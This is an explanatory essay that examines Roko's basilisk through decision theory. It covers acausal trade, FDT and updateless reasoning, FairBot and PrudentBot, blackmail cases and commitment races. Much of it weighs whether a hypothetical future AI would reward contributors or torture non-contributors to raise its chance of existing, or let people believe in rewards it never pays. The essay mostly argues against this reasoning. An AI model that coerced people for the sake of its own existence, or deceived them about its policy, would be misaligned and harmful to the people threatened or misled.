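The predictor in Newcomb's problem has to act before you choose. A future system comes after you, so it can look up what you did if a record survives, and would need to predict your choice only if none did. In that case, it might work out from your letters how you reasoned about such choices, and an FDT agent would treat that estimate as depending on her decision. If the system guessed from your age and address instead, she would attribute the connection to a common cause.

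It is harder for you to predict the system than for the system to predict you. LessWrong's wiki entry *Acausal Trade* says that the two parties may be unable to communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Each therefore has to predict the other. If you can't tell a system that rewards contributors from one that doesn't, you will behave the same way towards both, and a system's policy of rewarding contributors will not bring it any more contributions.

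Shared reasoning can link two agents' choices without prediction when both face the same question. Exact copies make the same choice, and Oesterheld argues that near copies almost certainly will too, if they differ only in, say, their skill at basketball or the font in which they read the question. But a contributor and a future system face different questions. The contributor decides whether to give money to something that doesn't exist yet, while the system decides whether to reward a gift it has already received.

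To connect the two decisions, you need a description that covers both. People find one easily in familiar cases. In Oesterheld's example, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left. If Bob then hurts his left arm, nobody expects him to bandage his right arm because Anna bandaged hers. In the contributor's case, it is far from clear which description to use. If both parties follow the rule "help those who would help you", your contribution is some evidence that the system will reward you. If the rule is "accept a small loss for a large expected gain", a system with nothing further to gain will follow it by keeping its resources. Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple way to say how decisions in different situations correlate.

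### Programs that read each other's source code

Computer scientists have studied mutual prediction under ideal conditions, where the players in a prisoner's dilemma are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In a simple example, both players submit a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two copies cooperate, and a player who switches to another program loses the other's cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this arrangement is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

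Each program could instead find out what the other will do by simulating it, but the first would then have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids the regress by using proofs. Its program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

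When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection, with neither program finding a proof. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, settles which occurs. It says that if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic proves "□S implies S", where □S means "there is a proof of S", then the system also proves S.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof has four steps:

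1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. A proof that both cooperate gives you a proof of each statement separately, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
3. Putting these together, □(A and B) implies (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves (A and B).

So both programs find their proofs and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that this works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. A practical version could search only proofs up to a certain length, and would still cooperate with its copy if the limit were large enough.

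FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer a program they call PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but defects against programs that always cooperate.

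A person who gives purely out of generosity, or on a guess without being able to check what the system will do, is much like the program that always cooperates. A system that reasoned like PrudentBot would take her money and pay her nothing. It would pay her only if she would have kept her money had the system not been going to pay.

Barasz and colleagues claim only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible. They describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial, and warn that the search for proofs might take too long to be practical. They see only a slight analogy with the way people read each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot.

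### What a person can know about a future system

Yudkowsky doubted that any human could be in Alice's position because of a requirement in his own timeless decision theory. He explained in 2014 that, under this theory, two agents must know certain things about each other before they can cooperate, even when both are trying to. He thought nobody on Earth, himself included, could meet the equivalent requirement for blackmail, even if they tried.

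He added that a blackmailing system would prefer to have you believe its threat and then not spend resources carrying it out. You would need to know very well how the system makes decisions to rule this out. The same applies to rewards, since a system would do best if you gave in the hope of payment and it then kept the money.

In Roko's scenario, a future system might have your emails, bank records and an excellent model of human psychology, but you don't have its code or know who will build it or how. Suppose you would contribute in 5 per cent of the worlds where the system will reward contributors and in 5 per cent of the worlds where it won't, because the things that persuade you, such as an article or a friend's advice, are equally common in both. Even if the system could predict you perfectly, its policy would make no difference to whether you contribute.

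### Whether a weak correlation is enough

A contributor can reply that, with $10 million at stake, she needs a difference in probability of just over 1 in 10,000, and that a rough similarity between her reasoning and the system's might supply it. Oesterheld's work on superrationality offers the most support for this reply. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced that term in 1983 for the idea that rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer and should therefore cooperate.

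In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, 20 people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting each other. Answering C adds $2 to each of the others' payoffs, and answering D adds $5 to your own. Everyone gets $38 if all answer C and $5 if all answer D. Suppose that your answering C makes each of the other 19 more likely to do so by d. You gain 19 × $2 × d in expectation and give up $5, so C is better if d is above 5/38, or about 13 per cent. With a million other players, the threshold falls to 2.5 in a million.

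Oesterheld applies this reasoning to civilisations elsewhere in a vast universe or multiverse. He supposes that 99.99 per cent of the agents there have no correlation with us. But if a billion others do, and our cooperation raises each one's chance of cooperating by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

Oesterheld says that his argument usually avoids gambling on a small chance of a large reward, because a small chance that recurs across many nearly independent agents makes some success very likely. He compares this to a box of a million balls, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, where you can be confident that quite a few are blue. A contributor usually has only one future system in mind, so a large reward has to offset her small chance of receiving it. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, she will almost certainly get nothing.

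She also has to show that the correlation is positive. Oesterheld considers whether some agents might correlate negatively with us, so that our cooperation makes them more likely to defect. He thinks evolution would rarely produce such agents, and he adds a mathematical argument. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of agents, a measure of how their choices vary together, can be as high as 1/4. Among n agents, it cannot fall below −1/(4(n − 1)), which is practically zero when n is a billion. But with one person and one system, n is 2 and the limits are −1/4 and 1/4, so this argument gives no reason to expect a positive correlation. The point about evolution is also hard to apply here, because engineers would have designed the system.

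Knowing what the others will do can also remove the correlation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' cards and tells each player how the others will answer. Your answer then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you may as well choose D. Similarly, if a future system has records of past donations, its decision about rewarding you gives it no new evidence about whether you gave, unless it is updateless. Oesterheld limits his argument to the multiverse because he thinks the conditions for superrationality are usually not met on Earth.

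People have some rough knowledge of what future systems might be like. Developers train language models on human writing, which contains a lot about gratitude and revenge, so later systems may have some tendency to reward help. That could conceivably be enough for a difference of 1 in 10,000. But the system would then be acting on a disposition from its training and a record of the gift, so this would be a causal reason to give, which a CDT agent could also accept. The acausal argument requires people to give more often in worlds where the system rewards them, because they have some insight into its reasoning. Rough knowledge of that kind is much harder to find.

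No one can measure the difference either. Distinguishing a payment rate of 3 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 with ordinary statistical confidence would require following roughly 80,000 contributors and as many non-contributors, and there are no cases to study yet. A contributor can still choose a number by judgement. But if she thinks 1 in 10,000 is reasonable, she has no clear reason to reject 1 in a million, which would give her $1,000 gift an expected return of $10.

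## Whether the system would follow through once it exists

The argument's third premise is that a future system will deliver the rewards or penalties that people expected from it. By the time it can do so, the contributions will already have had their effect.

It is hard to explain why a system would follow through if it has no built-in rule to reward contributors and no inclination toward gratitude or revenge. The acausal argument is supposed to show that even this system might do so.

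### What each decision theory recommends

If such a system follows CDT, it has no incentive to follow through, so it keeps its resources, as Bob did in the example with Alice. In 2014 Yudkowsky called this lack of incentive the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, in remarks that LessWrong's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk* reprints.

EDT doesn't give a running system a reason to follow through either. If people are more likely to build systems that follow through, then learning that a system does so is evidence that somebody will build it. But once the system is running, the probability that it exists is 1 whether or not it follows through, so following through is evidence only that it will have fewer resources left. An EDT agent takes both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem for the same reason. Recognising logical dependence doesn't change this if the system updates on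 what it observes, because it will observe that it exists.

That leaves an updateless system, provided that it chooses its policy from beliefs that don't yet include its own existence. Given those beliefs, a policy of following through might make the system more likely to exist.

### When delivery is worth the cost

Let q1 be the system's chance of existing if its policy is to deliver, and q0 its chance if its policy is to keep everything. U is the value it places on existing, compared with whatever would happen otherwise, and K is the cost of delivery. The policy of delivering is worth q1 × (U − K), because the system pays K only if it exists. The policy of keeping everything is worth q0 × U. So the system should follow through if

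(q1 − q0) × U > q1 × K

Dividing both sides by q1 × U shows that the share of the system's chance of existing that comes from the policy must exceed K/U. If delivering means giving up a millionth of U, the policy has to account for only a little more than a millionth of that chance. For a system with a 1 in 100 chance of existing, that is an increase of about 1 in 100 million.

A system that values its existence at $1,000 trillion could spend a millionth of that, $1 billion, on rewards, which is enough to give 100 contributors $10 million each. The objection that rewards and punishments waste resources is therefore weak against an updateless system. Yudkowsky accepted much the same point when he noted that most arguments against always defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are also, implicitly, arguments that a future system has some incentive to follow through.

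The cost matters more when you look at contributors one at a time. Suppose you give $1,000 to a project that needs $100 billion, and that its chance of success grows in proportion to its funding. Your gift then accounts for one part in 100 million of the system's chance of existing. For a $10 million reward to be worth paying, the system has to value its existence at more than $1,000 trillion. This assumes you gave only because of the reward. If just 1 in 100 of the people it pays gave for that reason, and the rest would have given anyway, the figure rises to $100,000 trillion. A system that expected to control several galaxies might still find the reward worth paying, but one that was merely very profitable would not.

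The condition is also harder to meet for the system Roko had in mind, since a benevolent system would count the suffering of the people it punished as part of K. K might therefore be extremely large even if the torture took very little computing power.

### Belief is cheaper than delivery

What moves contributors is their belief about the system's policy, which they can hold whether or not it is true.

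Take a system with U = 1,000,000 units and K = 1 unit. It has a 2 per cent chance of existing if people believe it will deliver, and a 1 per cent chance if they don't. Its prospects are then:

| | People believe it will deliver | People don't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| It delivers | 19,999.98 | 9,999.99 |
| It keeps its resources | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Whatever people believe, the system does slightly better by keeping its resources than by following through. Yudkowsky compared a system that is believed and then doesn't deliver to a player who secretly defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against someone who trusts them to cooperate.

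If people's beliefs always matched what the system would do, the system would be choosing between 19,999.98 and 10,000, and it would deliver. If people are equally likely to believe in delivery whether or not the system would deliver, q1 equals q0, so the left side of the condition is zero and any cost is too high. This objection is much stronger than the one about resources because it holds even if delivery costs almost nothing.

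A defender of the argument can reply that the match doesn't have to be good. With the numbers in the table, the system should deliver if doing so makes people one to two parts in a million more likely to believe that it will. The defender can argue that human beliefs about future systems are surely at least that reliable.

An updateless system chooses in advance what to do for each observation it might make, and it might observe how each contributor came to believe in the reward. It could therefore reward only people who had studied its design and could tell what it would do. Someone who contributed because a blog post persuaded her would have contributed even to a system that rewarded no one, so the system loses nothing by excluding her. Rewarding her would make sense only if ordinary hunches about future systems carry a little real information, and the system would be far better placed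 than she was to judge whether they do.

Yudkowsky thought that two AI agents that knew each other very well and were both keen to cooperate might overcome this obstacle. He explained the objection somewhat reluctantly, in case a reader saw how to repair the argument.

### Acting so as to have been created

It may still seem odd that an agent could have a reason to do something so that it will have existed. HonoreDB's LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011) tests the idea by putting a person in the system's position.

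A trustworthy being called Omega shows you two boxes with $100 in each and lets you take both boxes or only box B. Omega then tells you about Prometheus, a god who once looked through a set of blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to take just box B in this situation. His predictions were very good but not perfect. You now have to decide whether to take both boxes or give up $100 by taking only box B.

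In this case K is $100 and U is the value you place on your life, so an updateless agent that treats its own existence as uncertain takes only box B. Several commenters found this absurd. They said that they already existed, so taking both boxes would only show that Prometheus had misjudged them. Others replied that the same reasoning would lead you to take both boxes when the boxes are transparent, and that people who reason that way rarely find the million there.

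ArisKatsaris, one of the sceptics, proposed a more extreme case. Suppose Prometheus had created only people who he expected would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If his predictions are 99.99 per cent accurate, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for each one who takes the money. ArisKatsaris was happy to be the one who takes the money. An updateless agent has to choose mutilation, because if q1 is 0.9999 and q0 is 0.0001, the condition requires it to accept any injury that reduces the value of its life by less than about 99.99 per cent.

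Wolfgang Schwarz reached a similar result without gods in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, who knows they would make his life miserable. The man has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the right choice under FDT were not to have children, the man probably wouldn't exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under FDT he should have children.

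A later LessWrong post, *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, assigns numbers to this. A life without children is worth $1,000,000 to him, and a life with them is worth $100,000. His chance of existing is 99 per cent if FDT recommends having children and 1 per cent otherwise. Having children therefore has an expected value of 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, while not having them has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. An FDT agent therefore has children, accepting a life worth one-tenth as much to him in return for a higher chance of existing.

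Schwarz counts this against FDT, since a CDT agent in the same position would have no children and a much better life. The post replies that the comparison is unfair because it gives the CDT agent an FDT father. If every agent's father had used the agent's own decision procedure, CDT agents would hardly ever be born. A commenter answers that you already exist and can at most be uncertain about how many branches of reality contain you. Whether you should care about that number is arguably a matter of preference.

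The commenter's point also applies to a future system, for which following through makes sense only if it cares about possible worlds in which nobody ever built it. It could be extremely intelligent without caring about them. Another commenter, writing under HonoreDB's post, thought that an impartial AI wouldn't mind never having existed, because something equally good would presumably have existed in its place. If that is true of a benevolent system, U is small, and even a reward that takes few resources may not be worth giving.

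### Whether contributors are like Prometheus or like evolution

The second half of HonoreDB's post replaces Prometheus with Azathoth, a LessWrong nickname for evolution by natural selection. You exist because your ancestors had children. If you should leave $100 behind to please Prometheus, it seems you should also try to have as many descendants as possible, even if that means cheating or murdering. HonoreDB found this repugnant and asked readers to refute it.

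Their main reply was that evolution doesn't predict anything. It has no model of you, runs no computation like your deliberation, and can't respond to your failure to have children until you die without any. Your genes may influence both your wish for children and your ancestors' success in having them, but that makes the genes a common cause, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem.

HonoreDB wasn't fully convinced, because a predictor doesn't have to be a mind. Omega might simply find the past player who most reminds him of you and put a million dollars in your box if that player took only one box. But in the evolutionary version, the earlier players are your parents, and you know they had a child because you exist. That is like knowing that the player who resembles you took one box, so the million is already there and you may as well take both boxes.

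One commenter argued more generally that you have this kind of control over the past only while you don't know what happened. If you know what your ancestors did, or that they never weighed the considerations you are weighing now, your decision gives you no further information about them. Voting is similar. Your decision to vote a certain way gives you some control over like-minded voters, but only to the extent that it changes what you expect them to do, given everything else you know.

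A future system could consider whether its contributors were more like Prometheus or more like evolution. A donor would be like Prometheus if she had examined several designs and paid for one because she could see that it would reward her. But someone who gave money after reading an argument on a forum is more like evolution, because she never looked at the system.

The engineers are a better match for Prometheus, since they can inspect what they are building and discard versions that disappoint them. HonoreDB suggested in the comments that the Prometheus argument might be a "truly marvelous hack" for creating an AI that wants to do what its creators intended. That could help the engineers, but it would help a donor only if the engineers intended the system to pay donors.

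### Systems that begin with causal decision theory

A system that starts out with CDT may not keep it, since by CDT's own standards an agent that expects to meet predictors should change its decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) works out what it would change to.

Their first example is an agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Under CDT, the agent should rewrite itself before the copying so that it will cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If the agent misses this opportunity and gets another just after the copying, then under CDT it should not rewrite itself, because the change would affect only one player and the other might defect.

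A CDT agent that rewrites itself generally becomes an agent that takes into account dependence arising after the rewrite and ignores dependence that arose before it. Arbital's *Son of CDT* illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself. It takes both if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out from that what the successor would do. Any further agents the successor builds keep the same cut-off date.

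Soares and Fallenstein show that this gap can be expensive. In their retro-blackmail problem, a researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He hates risk, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and can rewrite itself after he has obtained the code but before he decides whether to release the virus.

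The system would do best to make itself unable to pay, because the researcher would foresee this from the original code and leave the virus alone. But a CDT system won't do this. The researcher bases his decision on a version of the system that he reconstructs from the original code, and nothing the real system does now can affect that version. If the reconstructed version makes itself unable to pay, the real system is safe without doing anything. If it doesn't, the researcher will release the virus, and the real system will be better off paying $100 million than losing $150 million. So the system keeps its ability to pay, and the researcher foresees this and collects the $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT system certain of being blackmailed would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from making it unable to pay.

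Early contributors to a future system are in the researcher's position, except that they have no source code. They make their predictions before the system exists, and therefore before it could rewrite itself. A system that started with CDT and then improved itself would treat those predictions as facts its conduct can't influence, so it would keep its money. It might make reliable promises to people who dealt with it after the rewrite, but that doesn't help someone deciding whether to give today.

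The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, the usual example of an agent paying for a benefit it has already received, is present when the driver decides whether to take her. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes her as running a model, while she talks to the driver, of what she will do once she reaches town. Even if she follows CDT, she would gladly rewrite herself in the desert so that she will pay later, because the rewrite would cause him to take her. A future system can't influence people's decisions this way, because it doesn't yet exist when they decide whether to help it.

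Making CDT updateless wouldn't be enough either. An agent using updateless CDT refuses to pay in an easier version of the blackmail case, where the researcher has its current code, but Soares and Fallenstein note that it still pays in the retro version. Similarly, the system's policy can't causally affect a contributor who decided years before anyone wrote the system. To have a reason to reward her, the system must be updateless and also recognise dependence that isn't causal.

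### Systems that are updateless from the start

Supporters of the argument can reply that a system doesn't have to begin with CDT. Its designers could give it an updateless theory that recognises logical dependence, and the retro-blackmail problem is a reason to do so. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about the problem partly to show that designers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the system, because a system with a flawed theory won't necessarily correct it. If designers took this advice and managed to formalise an updateless theory, they might build the kind of system that the third premise needs.

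Competition might also lead a system to adopt an updateless policy while it still knew very little. *Open-minded updatelessness*, another LessWrong post, suggests that early advanced systems could face commitment races, in which each party hurries to bind itself before its rivals do.

But it matters what the system believed when it became updateless. Suppose it makes its commitments a few seconds after somebody switches it on, because it is worried about rivals. It already knows that it exists, so the beliefs it uses to choose policies from then on set both q1 and q0 to 1. The condition for following through becomes 0 > K, which is false for any cost K. Such a system would have reasons to keep its commitments to rivals, but not to follow through on incentives meant to bring about its own creation.

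To reward early contributors, the system would have to choose its policy using beliefs that leave open whether anyone ever builds it. People who discuss updateless decision theory aren't sure that this makes sense. One commenter on HonoreDB's post warned against updating on your own existence, since there is no possible world in which you could learn that you don't exist. Another commenter, who was sympathetic to the theory, didn't know whether it allowed an agent to take the obvious fact of its own existence into account.

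*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes agents that revise their starting beliefs when they discover a possibility they had never thought of, and then reconsider their commitments accordingly. Such a system could discover after many years that it should have had a policy about early contributors, or just as easily that its existing policy was a mistake. Anyone trying to predict its behavior would have to guess which new possibilities it would later discover.

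Designers would probably have to choose the right starting beliefs deliberately. They have a reason to protect the system from blackmail by people who have seen its code, including early versions, but that reason doesn't apply to donors who have seen none of it. If the designers only wanted donors to get something back, writing the payments into the system's instructions would be much easier.

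## Threats from future systems and the policy of refusing them

Suppose somebody does build a system that carries out its threats, but it threatens only people it expects to give in. Someone who would never give in then has nothing to fear from it, even though giving in may look like the only rational choice because a donation is a small loss compared with torture.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and you, and she has written a program to publish it. Publication would cost each of you $1,000,000. Once the program is running, nothing can stop it except your wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that you will pay, and her predictions are perfect. You learn by letter that the program is running.

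CDT and EDT agents pay, because once the letter has arrived they must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. The blackmailer sent the letter because she predicted they would pay. Either agent would gladly have committed to refusing beforehand, given the chance.

An FDT agent refuses, even after receiving the letter. If her decision function outputs "pay", the blackmailer predicts this and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer never starts the program, and the agent loses nothing. The letter doesn't change this comparison, because whether she receives one depends on what her decision function outputs.

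A perfect predictor would never send her the letter, so the case becomes more interesting if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09 per cent chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and paying always costs $1,000. The FDT agent still refuses, although the letter means she is one of the unlucky few who will lose the million. If the chance of a mistake is 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average and she pays. (The paper prints 0.011 per cent here, evidently a slip, since the two policies break even at 0.1 per cent.)

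### How selective the threatener has to be

The same comparison works for other threats. Let D be the cost of complying and H the harm the threatener will do if you don't. Let t1 be your chance of receiving the threat if you are someone who complies, and t0 your chance if you are someone who refuses. Complying costs t1 × D on average and refusing costs t0 × H, so you should refuse if

t0 / t1 < D / H

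The greater the threatened harm, the harder this condition is to meet. If a system demands $1,000 and threatens something as bad for you as losing $1 billion, refusing is the better policy only if the system is less than a millionth as likely to threaten refusers as compliers. Under FDT, then, it makes sense to refuse only when the threatener is good enough at telling refusers from compliers.

A future system may have little reason to be so selective. In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob would gain 1,000 units from Alice's money and lose 50 by punishing her. Suppose he faces many people like Alice and can't tell who will give in. If a share f of them do, threatening everybody earns him an average of f × 1,000 − (1 − f) × 50 units per person, which is positive when f is above 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. So if one person in ten gives in, Bob gains by threatening everybody, even though he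 punishes the nine in ten who refuse.

If Bob could recognise committed refusers, there would be nothing to gain by threatening them. A system that predicted everyone perfectly would never have to punish anybody, because it would threaten only people who were going to give in.

An agent who never gives in to threats isn't worth threatening, provided the threatener can identify her. If a system can't reliably tell who would refuse, refusal protects people only if nearly everyone does it.

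### Threats and offers

A rule of refusing every demand would also rule out acausal trades that benefit both sides. Writers on the subject therefore usually recommend accepting mutually beneficial trades and ignoring threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion more or less harmful, gives the main reason, which is that giving in to a threat, unlike making a successful bargain, encourages other people to extort you.

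To apply this rule, you need a way to identify threats. One possible test is whether refusing leaves you worse off than if the other party had never existed, which is true of a threat but not of an offer. Another is why the other party would do the harmful thing. An extortionist would harm you only because the prospect of harm might influence you. A bank repossesses a house to get its money back and would do so even if the prospect influenced nobody, so a borrower who refused to pay her bank as if it were an extortionist would lose her house.

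The two tests agree about Roko's torture, but they can disagree about milder policies. Suppose everyone would have 10 units of welfare without the system. The system could easily give everyone 100, but it gives 100 to contributors and 20 to everyone else. Compared with a world without the system, non-contributors gain 10 units, so the policy looks like an offer. But if the system would have given everyone 100 had it not been trying to influence their earlier choices, non-contributors lose 80 units solely because of that attempt, so the policy looks like a threat. Under the rule, you would consider the deal on the first baseline and ignore it on the second, and decision theory doesn't determine which baseline to use.

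### Commitment races

A threatener might try to get around a policy of refusal by committing first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. The agents Kokotajlo describes likewise have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought the matter through.

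You make your decision long before a future system exists, but deciding earlier is not enough to avoid adapting to its commitment. If you first work out what it will demand and then ask how to respond, you are already adapting. If you settle on refusing without considering any particular demand, a system that later models you has to take your refusal as given. But the system can do the same thing by committing to punish refusers before it considers how people will respond.

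Kokotajlo worries about both sides making commitments in ignorance of each other. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

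Suppose systems A and B could each gain up to 10 units. B can have its full 10 while A gets 5, but each further unit for A reduces B's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives A 5 units and B 10, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each 6⅔. If A insists on 6⅔ and B on 10, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments force them to fight.

Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would get stuck like this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose you think $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky would have you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. You would still get $4 most of the time, but the proposer would average slightly less than $5 and so gain nothing by demanding more.

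You could treat Bob's threat similarly and give in with a probability slightly below 1/21, which is just low enough to make the threat unprofitable. But if Bob lost only 1 unit by punishing you, the limit would fall to 1/1,001, and the rule would be almost the same as always refusing.

Critics reply that a proposer may commit to the greedy demand before considering how you would respond, so that your policy can't influence it. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has said he doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general theory. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that superintelligences could avoid the problem by not simulating each other until they had committed, but within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that a small overlap between the two sides' demands need not lead to disaster.

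In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, published an agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. They might make a failed negotiation between two AI systems less destructive, but a contributor can't arrange such a change with a system that doesn't exist yet.

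She also can't rewrite her own code to make a resolution permanent, which may be fortunate. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he couldn't commit to anything at the time.

### Wavering targets and threats made regardless

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) suggests that someone who has already lost sleep over the basilisk, or sent money because of it, can still adopt a policy of never giving in. The post recommends a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier.

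An agent who makes this change may still be exposed to anyone who predicted her earlier self, as in the retro-blackmail problem. The post argues that people needn't worry, because nobody has modelled them closely enough for that to matter. This is less reassuring if a future system can read your old messages. But your past fear matters to such a system only as evidence of what you would do, and so do your years of ignoring the threat. If Bob can tell people apart, threatening you is worthwhile only if your chance of giving in is above 1 in 21, so you can waver a little and still not be worth threatening.

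Refusing does you more harm when the threatener acts regardless of your policy. In the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, its author compares such a threatener to a boulder. FDT and updateless agents get out of the way if their policy has no influence on which boulders come at them. The same reasoning applies to a system with a built-in grudge against non-contributors. For that system, t0 equals t1, so complying is better whenever it is less bad for you than the harm.

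Refusing can be the worse policy if there is even a small chance that a system would threaten you whether or not you would comply. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the systems that might threaten you would do so regardless, and the rest threaten only people who would comply. If complying costs $1,000 and the threatened harm is equivalent to losing $10 million, refusing costs $10,000 on average. FDT then favours complying, unless other systems would punish you for it.

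An extortionist therefore has a reason to make itself resemble a boulder by destroying its own ability to back down. Another commenter points out that an agent that has permanently disabled itself in this way may be a minion sent by another agent. Getting out of its way gives that other agent a reason to send more.

### Schwarz's and MacAskill's objections

Schwarz calls FDT's advice to refuse blackmail "insane". In his example, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

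Functional decision theory (FDT) would often recommend paying a blackmailer, as Schwarz does. If the demand is $1 and ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer targets refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. Schwarz and FDT's defenders still disagree about blackmailers that accurate, and he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

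As with Newcomb's problem, who does better depends on whom you compare. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do better, but FDT agents do better if you also count the letters they never receive. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count those letters, but notes that the engineer would do well to choose another theory in a world where someone punishes FDT agents.

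Yudkowsky and Soares call such a world unfair, because it punishes agents for their theory rather than their behaviour. They claim that FDT does best in all fair problems, but they haven't managed to define fairness precisely. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill considers this a weak argument as long as nobody can say which problems it covers.

Schwarz thinks you can get the benefits of refusing by changing an agent's preferences instead of its decision theory. If you are proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying, you will refuse under CDT too, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave you alone. But in mechanical blackmail, defiance would have to be worth more than $999,000 to you. People are sometimes proud enough to accept a modest harm rather than pay, but very few would accept prolonged torture.

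MacAskill's main objection is that FDT violates what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that you should take the best option when you know for certain what each one will give you. In his Bomb case, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and you are the last person in the universe.

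CDT and EDT agents pay $100 to take the right box. An FDT agent takes the left box despite the bomb in it, because a policy of taking the left box saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. At those odds, the policy is worthwhile unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

Abram Demski, who researches updateless decision theory, replied that you should judge the policy by the probabilities that held before anyone saw the boxes. By those probabilities, almost nobody who would take the left box ever finds a bomb in it. Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty left box, you can tell from the bomb in front of you that the predictor made a mistake, and an updateless agent takes the right box too. Demski's reply shows that FDT's advice is consistent, but it gives someone who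 cares only about the boxes in front of her no further reason to follow that advice.

MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to dispositions as well as acts. On this view, it can be right to become a person who refuses blackmail, even though paying is the right act once the letter has arrived. He also points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. If a blackmailer targets Scots because Scots have usually paid, an FDT agent from Scotland gains nothing by refusing, because the blackmailer's decision doesn't depend on hers.

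*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) develops this objection. Suppose one predictor checks your genes, another simulates you, and they always reach the same answer. FDT can still recommend different choices depending on which predictor you face. Someone following FDT might therefore refuse one blackmailer and pay another who would have threatened the same people.

The theory gained some academic recognition when the Journal of Philosophy published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which sets it out. But the 2026 critique reports that even Levinstein doesn't accept the theory, and the critic knows of no academic decision theorist who does.

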